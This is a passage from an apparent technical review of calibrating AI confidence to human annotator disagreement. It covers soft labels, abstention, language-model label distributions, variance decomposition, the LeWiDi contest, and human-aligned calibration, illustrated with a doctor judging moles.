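A developer who can retrain the model can use the human label distributions as training targets, called soft labels. Peterson and colleagues trained on soft labels in 2019, using CIFAR-10H. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) compared soft labels with majority labels on about 52,000 social media posts, each with one to five labels for hate speech. Soft labels brought the model slightly closer to the annotators' distributions and slightly improved its calibration, with little effect on how well it predicted the majority label. But the model remained highly confident on many posts that annotators disagreed about.

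Khurana and colleagues suspect that so few annotators gave the model too little to learn from, which fits Kohli's later results. Making soft labels by applying softmax to the vote counts may also have contributed, because it turned a vote of three to two into a target of 73% instead of 60%.

Crowd-Calibrator instead uses disagreement to decide when a model should withhold its answer. It keeps a model trained on majority labels and adds a second model that estimates how people would label the case. If the two distributions are too far apart, it gives no answer. For hate speech, the estimate came from small networks, each trained to imitate one annotator. For ChaosNLI, it came from a single network trained on the distributions of a hundred people's labels. Crowd-Calibrator beat existing abstention methods on ChaosNLI and roughly matched them on hate speech. In our example, the doctor would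 get no advice on a mole if the model's confidence was much higher than her colleagues' would be.

A small distance alone is a poor reason to trust an answer. If the model and the crowd are both split 50:50, the distance is zero, so the model still answers. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested a version that penalises answers the model is unsure about.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a language model

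Language models can estimate human disagreement without training on the task. A developer can read the probability the model gives each option as its next token (a word or part of a word), ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

Token probabilities are usually far more concentrated than people's answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages on the World Values Survey, using three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over all options, people's answers averaged 0.77, while token probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51 and stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87. The stated percentages were closer to people's answers overall because they better matched the shape of the distribution. Their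 top answers were only about as accurate as those from token probabilities.

That advantage can be misleading. When one of the models stated percentages without being told which country to imitate, they matched Mongolians' answers better than those of nearly all the other 65 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly, so a flat guess matched them well. When Liu and colleagues did name a group, on 37% of questions the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give. Stated percentages are therefore better read as a forecast of what people would answer than as the model's confidence in its own answer. Across three sets of opinion questions and six models, including GPT-4.1, the stated percentages had an average DistCE of 0.29.

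*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also used percentages stated by the model, citing tests by Meister and colleagues in which stated percentages matched human distributions better than token probabilities or sampled answers did. But part of the advantage over token probabilities comes from overconfidence in those probabilities, which calibration can reduce. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), calibrated token probabilities matched the human distribution best in 10 of 24 settings.

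Stated percentages also beat repeated sampling in the largest comparison of the two. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Stated percentages were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen cases and 98.3% on disputed ones. However, the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that answered perfectly would give the same label every time, even if it could predict that 40% of people disagreed. Taking only ten samples per case also adds noise. The result is a good reason to ask for percentages, but it doesn't show that sampling would do as badly with a different prompt.

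### How large the errors are

Repeated sampling did poorly on emotions too. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing one of 28 categories each time. Three to five people had labelled each comment. The "fitted" column shows the best of three simple corrections to the models' output.

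| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | After fitting to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this dataset | 0.299 | – |

If people split evenly between two emotions, even a model that predicted that split perfectly would have an average divergence of about 0.09 from the labels of three annotators. Disagreement among annotators explains only part of the gap, though. On comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four language models labelled too many comments as disapproval or annoyance and too few as neutral. Much of the error therefore came from predicting the wrong emotion, which lowering the models' confidence wouldn't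 fix.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, found a similar mixture of problems when they used language models to judge texts. They compared token probabilities with human ratings on 14 tasks, including ChaosNLI. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The distance is calculated with natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.83.

| Method | ChaosNLI | Average over 14 tasks |
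|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.371 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling on human distributions | 0.220 | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration on human distributions | 0.214 | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.198 | 0.352 |

On ChaosNLI, scaling with a single temperature produced most of the improvement, so the main fault was overconfidence. Across all 14 tasks it produced less than half, because most of them use rating scales and the judge often favoured the wrong ratings. When Lyu and colleagues had the judge rate the factual consistency of summaries, temperature scaling lowered the distance from 0.772 to 0.622. Dirichlet calibration, which can shift probability between ratings, lowered it to 0.209.

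Human-Residual Steering, their own method, adds a learned correction to the model's internal activations at one layer, so the correction can depend on the text as well as on the model's output. Retraining part of the model did slightly better, with an average of 0.338, but required adjusting 88 times as many parameters. Both need human labels from the task at hand, and early tests suggested that a correction learned on one task transfers poorly to others. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) also found that training on human distributions brought judges closer to people. Without that training, KL divergence was typically above 2, which happens when a model gives almost no probability to labels that many people chose.

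Always answering "50%" is a simple benchmark for such errors. In Ni and colleagues' disputed cases, between a third and a half of annotators chose the less popular of two labels, so this answer would be off by at most 0.17. The language models' average errors were larger, ranging from 0.19 to 0.29 across all the datasets and prompting methods, because the models strongly favored one label where people were nearly evenly split.

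Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better. One of their best results was ModernBERT's error of only 0.09 on disputed chatbot replies, but the model had learned almost nothing about which replies people dispute. On randomly chosen replies, the correlation between its predicted disagreement and people's actual disagreement was 0.003. It probably achieved the low error by giving middling percentages to everything.

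### Does reasoning help?

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on problems with a single checkable answer, such as those in mathematics, which might make them worse at representing disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models came closer to the human distribution in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen cases, but in only 18% on disputed cases. Making the reasoning models think for longer did not reliably improve their results on disputed cases. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved theirs in 70% of comparisons on those cases.

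A close reading of 40 cases suggests one possible explanation. In 85% of the cases, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary models gave more weight to differences between people.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) measured the token probabilities of seven open reasoning models on the three parts of ChaosNLI, before and after the models had written their reasoning. Divergence from the human distribution fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and part, though usually not by much. On one part, for example, the range went from 0.077–0.095 to 0.072–0.083. Chen, Hull and colleagues compared each model with itself, while Ni and colleagues compared models with different training. Their results seem to conflict, but both can hold if training for single answers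 makes a model worse at representing disagreement and writing out its reasoning recovers some of the loss.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the same part of ChaosNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in divergence. A reasoning chain can therefore determine which answer the model ranks first while having little influence on how it divides the remaining probability.

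Using a larger model doesn't reliably improve the match to the human label distribution either. In Ni and colleagues' tests, predictions of the majority label improved with model size in 87% of settings, but the match to the distribution on disputed cases improved in only 57%.

### Can language models tell which cases divide people?

A model with the wrong percentages could still be useful to our doctor if it were less certain about the moles her colleagues dispute. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, the correlation between the spread of a language model's answers and the spread of people's labels was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. The highest achievable correlation may not be much above 0.47, because each comment has too few labels to give more than a rough measure of how much people disagree.

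Disagreement between models may be more informative than a single model's uncertainty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Language models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and the models disagreed with one another more on those texts. A developer could therefore run several models and have people review the texts on which the models disagree.

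It is more doubtful whether such a group of models could replace the human annotators. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that pooled answers from different models can produce distributions similar to people's, but that the models disagree in their own patterns. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, are more optimistic and describe language models as a principled tool for estimating what groups of people think. The choice of test also matters, because scoring models against pooled labels often makes them appear to match or surpass people where human raters disagree (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026).

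## Does the average label distribution describe the people who decide?

Most work on label distributions assumes that annotators draw their labels independently from one shared distribution, an assumption Baan and colleagues state explicitly. If seven of ten doctors label a mole benign and three label it malignant, this assumption implies that any doctor who looks at the mole has a 70% chance of calling it benign. But the same split would arise if seven of the doctors always called it benign and three always called it malignant. A model that gives "benign" a 70% chance would then match the ten labels perfectly without describing any individual doctor.

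### Disagreement within and between doctors

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that doctor *i* would say "benign" if she saw the mole afresh, and let *q* be the average of these chances over all doctors. The variance of one label from a randomly chosen doctor is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 for a 70:30 split. It has two parts:

$$q(1-q) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within doctors}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{between doctors}}$$

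If every doctor has a 70% chance of saying "benign", the variance within doctors is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the variance between doctors is 0. If 70% of doctors are certain of "benign" and 30% are certain of "malignant", the variance within doctors is 0 and the variance between doctors is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The table adds a case in between.

| Each doctor's chance of saying "benign" | Variance within doctors | Variance between doctors | Same doctor gives the same label twice | Two doctors agree |
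|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 90% for half, 50% for the other half | 0.17 | 0.04 | 66% | 58% |
| 100% for seven in ten, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 100% | 58% |

A dataset with one label per doctor looks the same in all three cases. A model that outputs 70:30 has a DistCE of 0 in each.

Our doctor needs different advice in the two cases, though. If everyone wavers, she learns no more from a colleague's opinion than from looking again herself, so she needs more evidence about the mole, such as a biopsy or another photograph in three months. If her colleagues form two firm camps, each of them is sure, and it would be false to tell her that "doctors are unsure about this mole." A second look won't change anyone's answer, so she would do better to learn why the three say malignant and whether biopsies tend to prove them right.

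### Telling the two apart

Researchers can measure how much of the variance is within people by asking them to label the same case twice. For melanoma, *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study by Elmore and colleagues in which 187 general pathologists read slides of pigmented lesions. They agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with each other 55% of the time. Dividing the disagreement rates, 33% by 45%, suggests that nearly three quarters of the variance was within pathologists. This estimate is rough because it averages over easy and hard lesions, and because any pathologists who remembered a slide would have looked more consistent than they were.

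On other tasks, annotators look more like the two camps. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But the correlation between different annotators' ratings of meaning was just 0.45.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeated labels to remove the wavering. They wanted each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often. If people contradict themselves on a share *r* of repeated yes-or-no questions, the chance that any one label differs from the person's primary label is

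$$p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

When every doctor wavers on the mole, *r* is 0.42 and the flip rate is 0.3. Subtracting the expected flips leaves no doctor whose usual answer is "malignant". If the doctors instead split into two groups that never change their answers, *r* is 0 and the share stays at 30%. For a large dataset of toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues estimated an average flip rate of 0.12. At that rate, a 30% share of labels would correspond to about 24% of people.

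Much disagreement remained after this correction. Models for that dataset had a reported AUROC of 0.95 against majority labels, but even a perfect predictor of the majority would reach only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. A platform has to keep or remove each comment, so some readers will object however well its model predicts the distribution. But for moles, I would be wary of discarding the wavering, because a lesion on which every doctor wavers is probably a hard case.

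A doctor's label also doesn't show how sure she is. If she thinks a mole is 70% likely to be benign and has to pick one answer, she should pick "benign" every time. Ten doctors who felt that way would vote 10 to 0, which would hide their doubts. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, make this point with annotators who are all 51% sure of one label and 49% of another. They asked 248 people to label small photographs by giving the most probable label and its probability, a second label if they wished, and any labels they could rule out. Models trained on about six people's answers per photograph performed about as well as models trained on 51 people's votes, although each answer took longer to collect.

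The variance split also doesn't show who is right. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate the difficulty of a case from lasting differences between annotators and from passing lapses such as fatigue. One of their examples is a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, which one annotator always marks true and another always marks false because only the first has medical knowledge. The disagreement comes entirely from a lasting difference between the annotators, but the second is still wrong. Their framework also allows for tasks in which each person has their own correct answer, and it includes a test of whether a shared answer or individual answers fit a dataset better. A developer might reasonably model individual views on hate speech, but whether tissue is melanoma is a matter of fact, and a minority that consistently disagrees may be mistaken.

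### Predicting one person's choices

AI suggestions can change what people write down. Predicting what a person would choose unaided therefore requires different data from tuning confidence to improve the decision she makes after seeing the AI's answer. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that annotators labelling video became more consistent with one another when they started from an AI's suggestions, though the variety of their class labels barely changed.

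A forecast of unaided choices takes the case and the person as inputs. Developers can give a network a separate output for each annotator, have it learn a set of numbers to represent each annotator, or put a person's past labels into a language model's prompt. To test the forecast, they hold back some of each person's choices and score the predicted probabilities against them, using the Brier score or log loss (the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the choice the person made).

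The variance split limits how much such a model can gain. A forecast of 70% for every doctor has an expected Brier score of 0.21 in all three rows of the table. Knowing each doctor's own chance would lower the score to 0.17 in the middle row and to 0 for the two camps, but would not change it where all doctors have the same chance.

Calibration can also fail for each person while looking perfect overall. Suppose one doctor calls 90% of moles benign, another calls 50% benign, and a model predicts 70% for both. If both doctors label the same number of moles, the forecast is calibrated overall but off by 20 percentage points for each doctor. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) therefore reports ECE and Brier score separately for each of four people who outlined regions in medical scans. Such checks need many choices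 per person, because with only twenty, a doctor's observed share of "benign" labels can easily be ten points off by chance. A developer with too few choices per person may have to check calibration for groups instead, such as dermatologists and family doctors.

A general-purpose language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for measuring human agreement. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets and computed ECE against several targets, including an individual annotator and the human majority. The models' confidence predicted whether they would repeat their own label better than it predicted whether people would agree with it. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share of tweets the models marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

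### A contest with both targets

The largest direct comparison of the two targets comes from the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, or LeWiDi. Leonardelli and colleagues asked teams to predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. Fifteen teams took part, and eleven of them predicted individual annotators' labels. The table compares the lowest error with that of a baseline that always predicts the most common answer in the training data.

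| Dataset | Annotators | Distribution error: best / baseline | Individual error: best / baseline | Lowest error on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 | Opt-ICL |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 | Opt-ICL |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 | twinhter |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 | twinhter |

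For irony and for whether a statement follows, the distribution error is the Manhattan distance and the individual error is the error rate. For the two rating scales, the distribution error is the Wasserstein distance and the individual error is the average distance as a share of the scale.

Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter took the first three places in both tasks, in that order. That makes sense, because all three predicted individuals' labels first and then added them up to get a distribution. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) found a similar benefit with images. Training one detector per annotator and combining them gave better-calibrated predictions than training on mixed labels, though the study had only two annotators.

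Success at predicting label distributions did not guarantee success at predicting individual annotators' labels. On irony, the team BoN Appetite beat the baseline on distributions, scoring 0.466 against 0.518 (lower is better), but got 41.4% of individual labels wrong, compared with the baseline's 31.6%. PromotionGo tied for first place on irony distributions without modelling individual annotators.

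Individual annotators' labels were hardest to predict in the irony dataset, where only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 28.9% of labels wrong. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect this was because the dataset had so many annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, since the sarcasm dataset had more annotators and fewer labels from each, yet the best system cut the individual error there by a third. The two datasets with four annotators also came with written explanations of the labels, which the three leading systems used and few other datasets have.

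The individual task scored a single predicted label, so a system that was 51% sure of an annotator's answer got the same score as one that was 99% sure. The results therefore show how often systems correctly guessed people's choices, but not whether their probabilities were calibrated to those people. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so a hospital trying to predict a newly hired doctor's decisions would face a harder problem.

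### Whose choices are predictable?

An annotator's past labels seem to predict their judgments better than their demographics do. Opt-ICL gained a lot from examples of past labels and almost nothing from demographics, and *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion. However, one LeWiDi team found nationality and ethnicity useful. *Jury Learning* had already shown that modelling individuals can reduce error. Its predictions of individual jurors' toxicity ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on aggregated labels.

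Some differences between people are simply differences in threshold. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may just have needed more training, but experts differ too. The eight pathologists studied by Haggenmüller and colleagues diagnosed invasive melanoma in 18.8% to 28.9% of the same lesions, and non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% to 18.6%. A single adjustment per person can correct for such a difference. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that choosing a separate threshold for each person improved a toxicity classifier's accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for a separate threshold for each demographic group.

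Personal models do worst for the people whom the average already describes badly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the larger the prediction error. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.025 to the squared error, with the full rating range scaled to 1. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task about how sentences relate to each other.

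There are two possible reasons, and we can't distinguish them using single labels. An annotator may hold a firm minority view that the algorithm fails to learn because it also learns from other people's labels. Or the annotator may answer erratically, which produces disagreement that no algorithm could predict. The difference matters for our doctor because only the first problem is worth fixing with a better model.

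Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected larger errors for annotators who supplied fewer labels, but found no significant effect. This is compatible with Opt-ICL's gains from past labels, because Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had supplied more labels with people who had supplied fewer, whereas the Opt-ICL team compared predictions for the same people with and without their examples.

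### A label is not a decision

Even a perfect forecast of the label our doctor would give a mole doesn't settle whether she should order a biopsy. Suppose a missed cancer costs nine times as much as a needless biopsy. If the chance of malignancy is *r*, leaving the mole alone has an expected cost of 9*r*, and a biopsy has an expected cost of 1 − *r*. The biopsy is the better choice whenever

$$9r > 1-r, \quad\text{that is, } r > 0.10$$

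If the chance of malignancy is 30%, the expected loss is 2.7 for leaving the mole and 0.7 for the biopsy. She should order the biopsy even though the mole is probably benign.

If she followed the majority label for the hundred moles from the first section, she would biopsy 20, needlessly in 6 cases, and miss 11 of the 25 melanomas. Counting each missed melanoma as nine needless biopsies, her total loss would be 6 + 9 × 11 = 105. If she also biopsied the thirty moles that three in ten doctors called malignant, she would order 30 needless biopsies in all and miss 5 melanomas, for a total loss of 30 + 9 × 5 = 75.

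The threshold applies to the risk of cancer, though, not to the share of doctors who say "malignant". On those thirty moles, the share was 30% but the risk was 20%. A doctor with a 10% threshold would act on a 20% risk, while a colleague with a 25% threshold would leave the mole alone, even if they agreed completely about what they saw.

To estimate risk from labels, we need to know how often doctors are wrong. Suppose they label 90% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles "malignant", regardless of how the individual mole looks. If 30% of the labels for a group of moles are "malignant", then about 14% of the moles are melanomas, since (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.14. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) develops corrections of this kind for annotators with different error rates, and warns that recalibrating a model towards annotators' agreement can make it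 worse calibrated to the truth.

Dermatologists act on more than their most likely diagnosis. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, the expert panel found 272 melanomas. In 35 of these cases, the treating dermatologist's main diagnosis was something else, but they ordered a biopsy to rule melanoma out. A model trained only on the main diagnoses would learn from these cases as if the dermatologist had not suspected melanoma.

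A developer therefore needs records of biopsies to forecast them. But a doctor may order many biopsies because she overestimates the risk or because she minds missed cancers more than her colleagues do. A model fitted to her choices would copy any such mistake along with her preference.

### When annotators and users differ

The people who label the data are often not the people who will use the model. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of its participants agreed with a widely used classifier on comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. A classifier calibrated to its annotators can therefore be badly overconfident about whether its users will find a comment toxic.

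A developer can partly correct for this by choosing whose labels count. In an experiment for *Jury Learning*, 18 moderators of online communities picked the mix of annotators that a toxicity model should represent. The share of non-white members in their panels was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and using these panels changed 14% of the model's classifications. This approach works only if the dataset includes enough annotators like the intended users.

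In medicine, annotators and the people who decide can differ in expertise. Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel had a median of 34 years' experience, and it disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists on 14.9% of lesions. A label distribution from such a panel could describe the tissue more accurately but be worse at predicting what a local doctor would say. The stakes also differ, because an annotator who mislabels a photograph doesn't have to face the patient and may have no reason to lean towards caution.

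The difference in information may be the hardest to correct. An annotator usually sees only a photograph, while our doctor can feel the mole, ask whether it has changed and compare it with the patient's others. At one of the eight hospitals, the pathologists disagreed with the expert panel on only 5.7% of lesions, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other five hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital often examined ambiguous lesions with a special microscope before surgery and gave its pathologists the findings. It also required two people to confirm every melanoma, so the extra information may not explain the whole gap. Collecting more labels from people who see only the photograph would not show how a doctor with those findings would judge the mole.

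## What must an AI's confidence satisfy to be useful beside a person's own judgement?

A doctor who has felt a mole and asked about its history has her own confidence *h* that it is malignant before she sees the AI's confidence *b*. She then has to combine the two into one decision. If the AI is calibrated against biopsies, a fraction *b* of all the moles given that score are malignant, but the fraction may differ among those she already finds suspicious.

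Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez model this situation in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. The AI sees some features of a case, such as a photograph, and the person may also see others. She forms her own confidence *h*, which takes one of a few levels such as "low" or "high", before seeing the AI's confidence *b*. Then she either acts or holds back, and her utility depends on that decision and the outcome. Acting has higher utility than holding back if the mole is malignant, and lower utility if it is harmless.

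If she knew the exact chance of malignancy, she would act whenever it exceeded a threshold *c*:

$$c = \frac{\text{cost of acting needlessly}}{\text{cost of acting needlessly} + \text{cost of failing to act}}$$

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, *c* is 0.10, as in the previous section. If she earns one point for each correct diagnosis, *c* is 0.5.

A policy is a rule that turns *h* and *b* into a decision. It is monotone if raising *h*, *b* or both never changes the decision from acting to holding back. For example, a doctor with a monotone policy who orders a biopsy when both numbers are 0.7 would also order one when both are 0.8. The definition holds everything else fixed, so the doctor can still make different decisions for two patients with the same numbers if the clinic is full on one day and not the other.

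Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a decision maker rational, because higher confidence is supposed to mean a higher chance of the outcome. That label is too strong, since someone who knew the true chance for every pair of numbers would maximise her payoff even if that meant breaking the rule. The assumption is easier to defend as a claim about psychology. People treat a higher number as a stronger reason to act, and are unlikely to discover a policy in which it is sometimes a weaker one.

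### A calibrated AI beside an informed doctor

Suppose the doctor's confidence is low or high, the AI reports 0.4 or 0.6, and all four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of moles that are malignant in each combination.

| | AI reports 0.4 | AI reports 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
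| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since malignancy is more common when the doctor is more confident. But when both confidences are at their higher value, only 45% of the moles are malignant, a smaller share than when just one is. This could happen if scratching makes harmless moles look alarming both in photographs and to the naked eye.

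The person's and the AI's confidence each have two levels, so there are only six monotone policies. The next table compares them with the best policy, monotone or not, counting "high" and 0.6 as leaning towards malignant.

| The doctor diagnoses malignancy when | Monotone? | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | 50.0% |
| Both lean towards malignant | Yes | 47.5% |
| Her own confidence is high | Yes | 57.5% |
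| The AI reports 0.6 | Yes | 60.0% |
| At least one leans towards malignant | Yes | 70.0% |
| Always | Yes | 50.0% |
| Exactly one leans towards malignant | No | 72.5% |

The best monotone policy is right 70% of the time, and the best policy of any kind is right 72.5% of the time. Choosing at random among monotone policies can't exceed 70%, because the resulting accuracy is an average of theirs.

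The same argument works for any payoff. It requires only one AI score at which the chance of malignancy is above *c* at a lower level of the doctor's confidence and below *c* at a higher level. She should then act at the lower level and not at the higher one, which no monotone policy does. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez construct infinitely many such cases in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative.

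Our doctor could in principle learn the better policy from experience, but she would have to see about 1,500 cases. She would need about 380 biopsy results from moles that alarmed both her and the AI before a 95% confidence interval around 45% excluded 50%, and those moles are only a quarter of her cases.

How much she loses by acting monotonically depends on her threshold. If she orders a biopsy whenever the risk reaches 0.25, she loses nothing, because three of the four combinations have a risk above 0.25 and acting on all three is monotone. She loses only if her threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.75. Suppose instead that she is deciding on major surgery and assigns a loss of 3 to a needless operation and 2 to a missed one, so her threshold *c* is 0.6. For 100 patients, the total loss is 100 if she never operates, 87.5 under the best monotone policy and 68.75 under the best policy overall.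 By acting monotonically, she forgoes 60% of the reduction in loss that the two sources of confidence could have given her.

A better model of the photographs might not help. If the photographs come in just two kinds, with 40% malignant in one and 60% in the other, the AI's scores are exactly right given everything it sees. The problem comes from what the doctor knows that the photograph doesn't show. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proves that the same problem can occur when the AI's scores vary continuously.

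Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a separate negative result about rules for combining a person's confidence with an AI's that are fixed before anyone knows how the two relate. They assume that both are calibrated, as our doctor would be if she stated 42.5% for "low" and 57.5% for "high". Any such rule will, in some setting, be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. In the example, the rule of diagnosing malignancy only when both lean that way is right 47.5% of the time, which is worse than the doctor alone, the AI alone or a coin toss.

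The one exception is that a calibrated source is safe to follow when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1; 0.95 is not enough. Peng and colleagues explain that a calibrated prediction is generally no longer calibrated once we also know the other party's prediction. In the example, when the AI gives 0.6, the probability is 75% if the doctor's confidence is "low" and 45% if it is "high". To find these probabilities, a developer needs records that contain both confidences and the outcome.

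### Human alignment and its errors

The property missing from the example is human alignment. An AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the chance of the outcome never falls when neither confidence falls:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the mole is malignant. The two need not agree. A doctor and an AI could lean in opposite directions on most moles and still be aligned, provided that the moles on which both are more confident are at least as often malignant.

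The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

$$\max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \big[P(Y=1 \mid h, b) - P(Y=1 \mid h', b')\big]$$

The largest violation in the example is a drop of 0.30. When the AI reports 0.6, the chance of malignancy falls from 0.75 to 0.45 as the doctor's confidence rises from low to high. The only other violation occurs when her confidence is high, and the chance falls from 0.70 to 0.45 as the AI's score rises.

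The expected alignment error is the sum of all violations divided by the number of ordered pairs of combinations. There are nine such pairs here, counting each combination paired with itself, so the error is (0.30 + 0.25) / 9 ≈ 0.06. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, divide by the number of combinations instead. There are four here, so their version gives about 0.14. Values from papers that use different definitions therefore aren't comparable. Both versions also give a rare combination as much weight as a common one.

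Both errors depend on how finely an analyst groups the confidences. For one set of recorded predictions about people's incomes, the maximum alignment error was 0.30 with three levels of human confidence and eight of AI confidence, and 0.67 with four and ten. Sampling noise probably contributes, because the maximum is the error for whichever pair of groups appears worst. With 30 cases in each of two groups, the difference between their observed frequencies can have a standard error of about 0.13 even if the true frequencies are equal.

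### What alignment guarantees

Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. One optimal policy is to act exactly when the chance of malignancy given *h* and *b* exceeds *c*. This policy is monotone because raising either confidence can't lower that chance, and so can't change the decision from acting to not acting.

The theorem also covers approximate alignment. An AI is α-aligned if violations are at most α after setting aside up to a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Then there is a monotone policy whose expected payoff falls short of the best by at most

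$$\alpha\left[u(1,1) - u(0,1) + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(u(0,0) - u(1,0)\big)\right]$$

where *u*(*t*, *y*) is the payoff from decision *t* when the outcome is *y*. If the payoff is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the bound is 2.5α. Part of it comes from combinations where monotonicity forces the wrong decision. The chance of malignancy there is within α of 50%, so the wrong decision costs at most 2α in accuracy. The remaining α/2 covers the cases set aside, on which the policy could be wrong every time.

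The bound is loose: with α = 0.30, it allows a loss of 75 percentage points in the example, where the actual loss is 2.5 points. The actual loss is small because monotonicity forces an error in only one combination, where the two outcomes are almost equally likely. A low alignment error therefore limits how much a person can lose, but a high one doesn't show that the loss is large.

Alignment, like calibration, does not measure how informative the AI is. An AI that reports 0.5 for every mole in the example is perfectly calibrated and perfectly aligned, but the doctor can do no better with it than follow her own judgement, which is right 57.5% of the time. With the misaligned AI, she could reach 70% even with a monotone policy.

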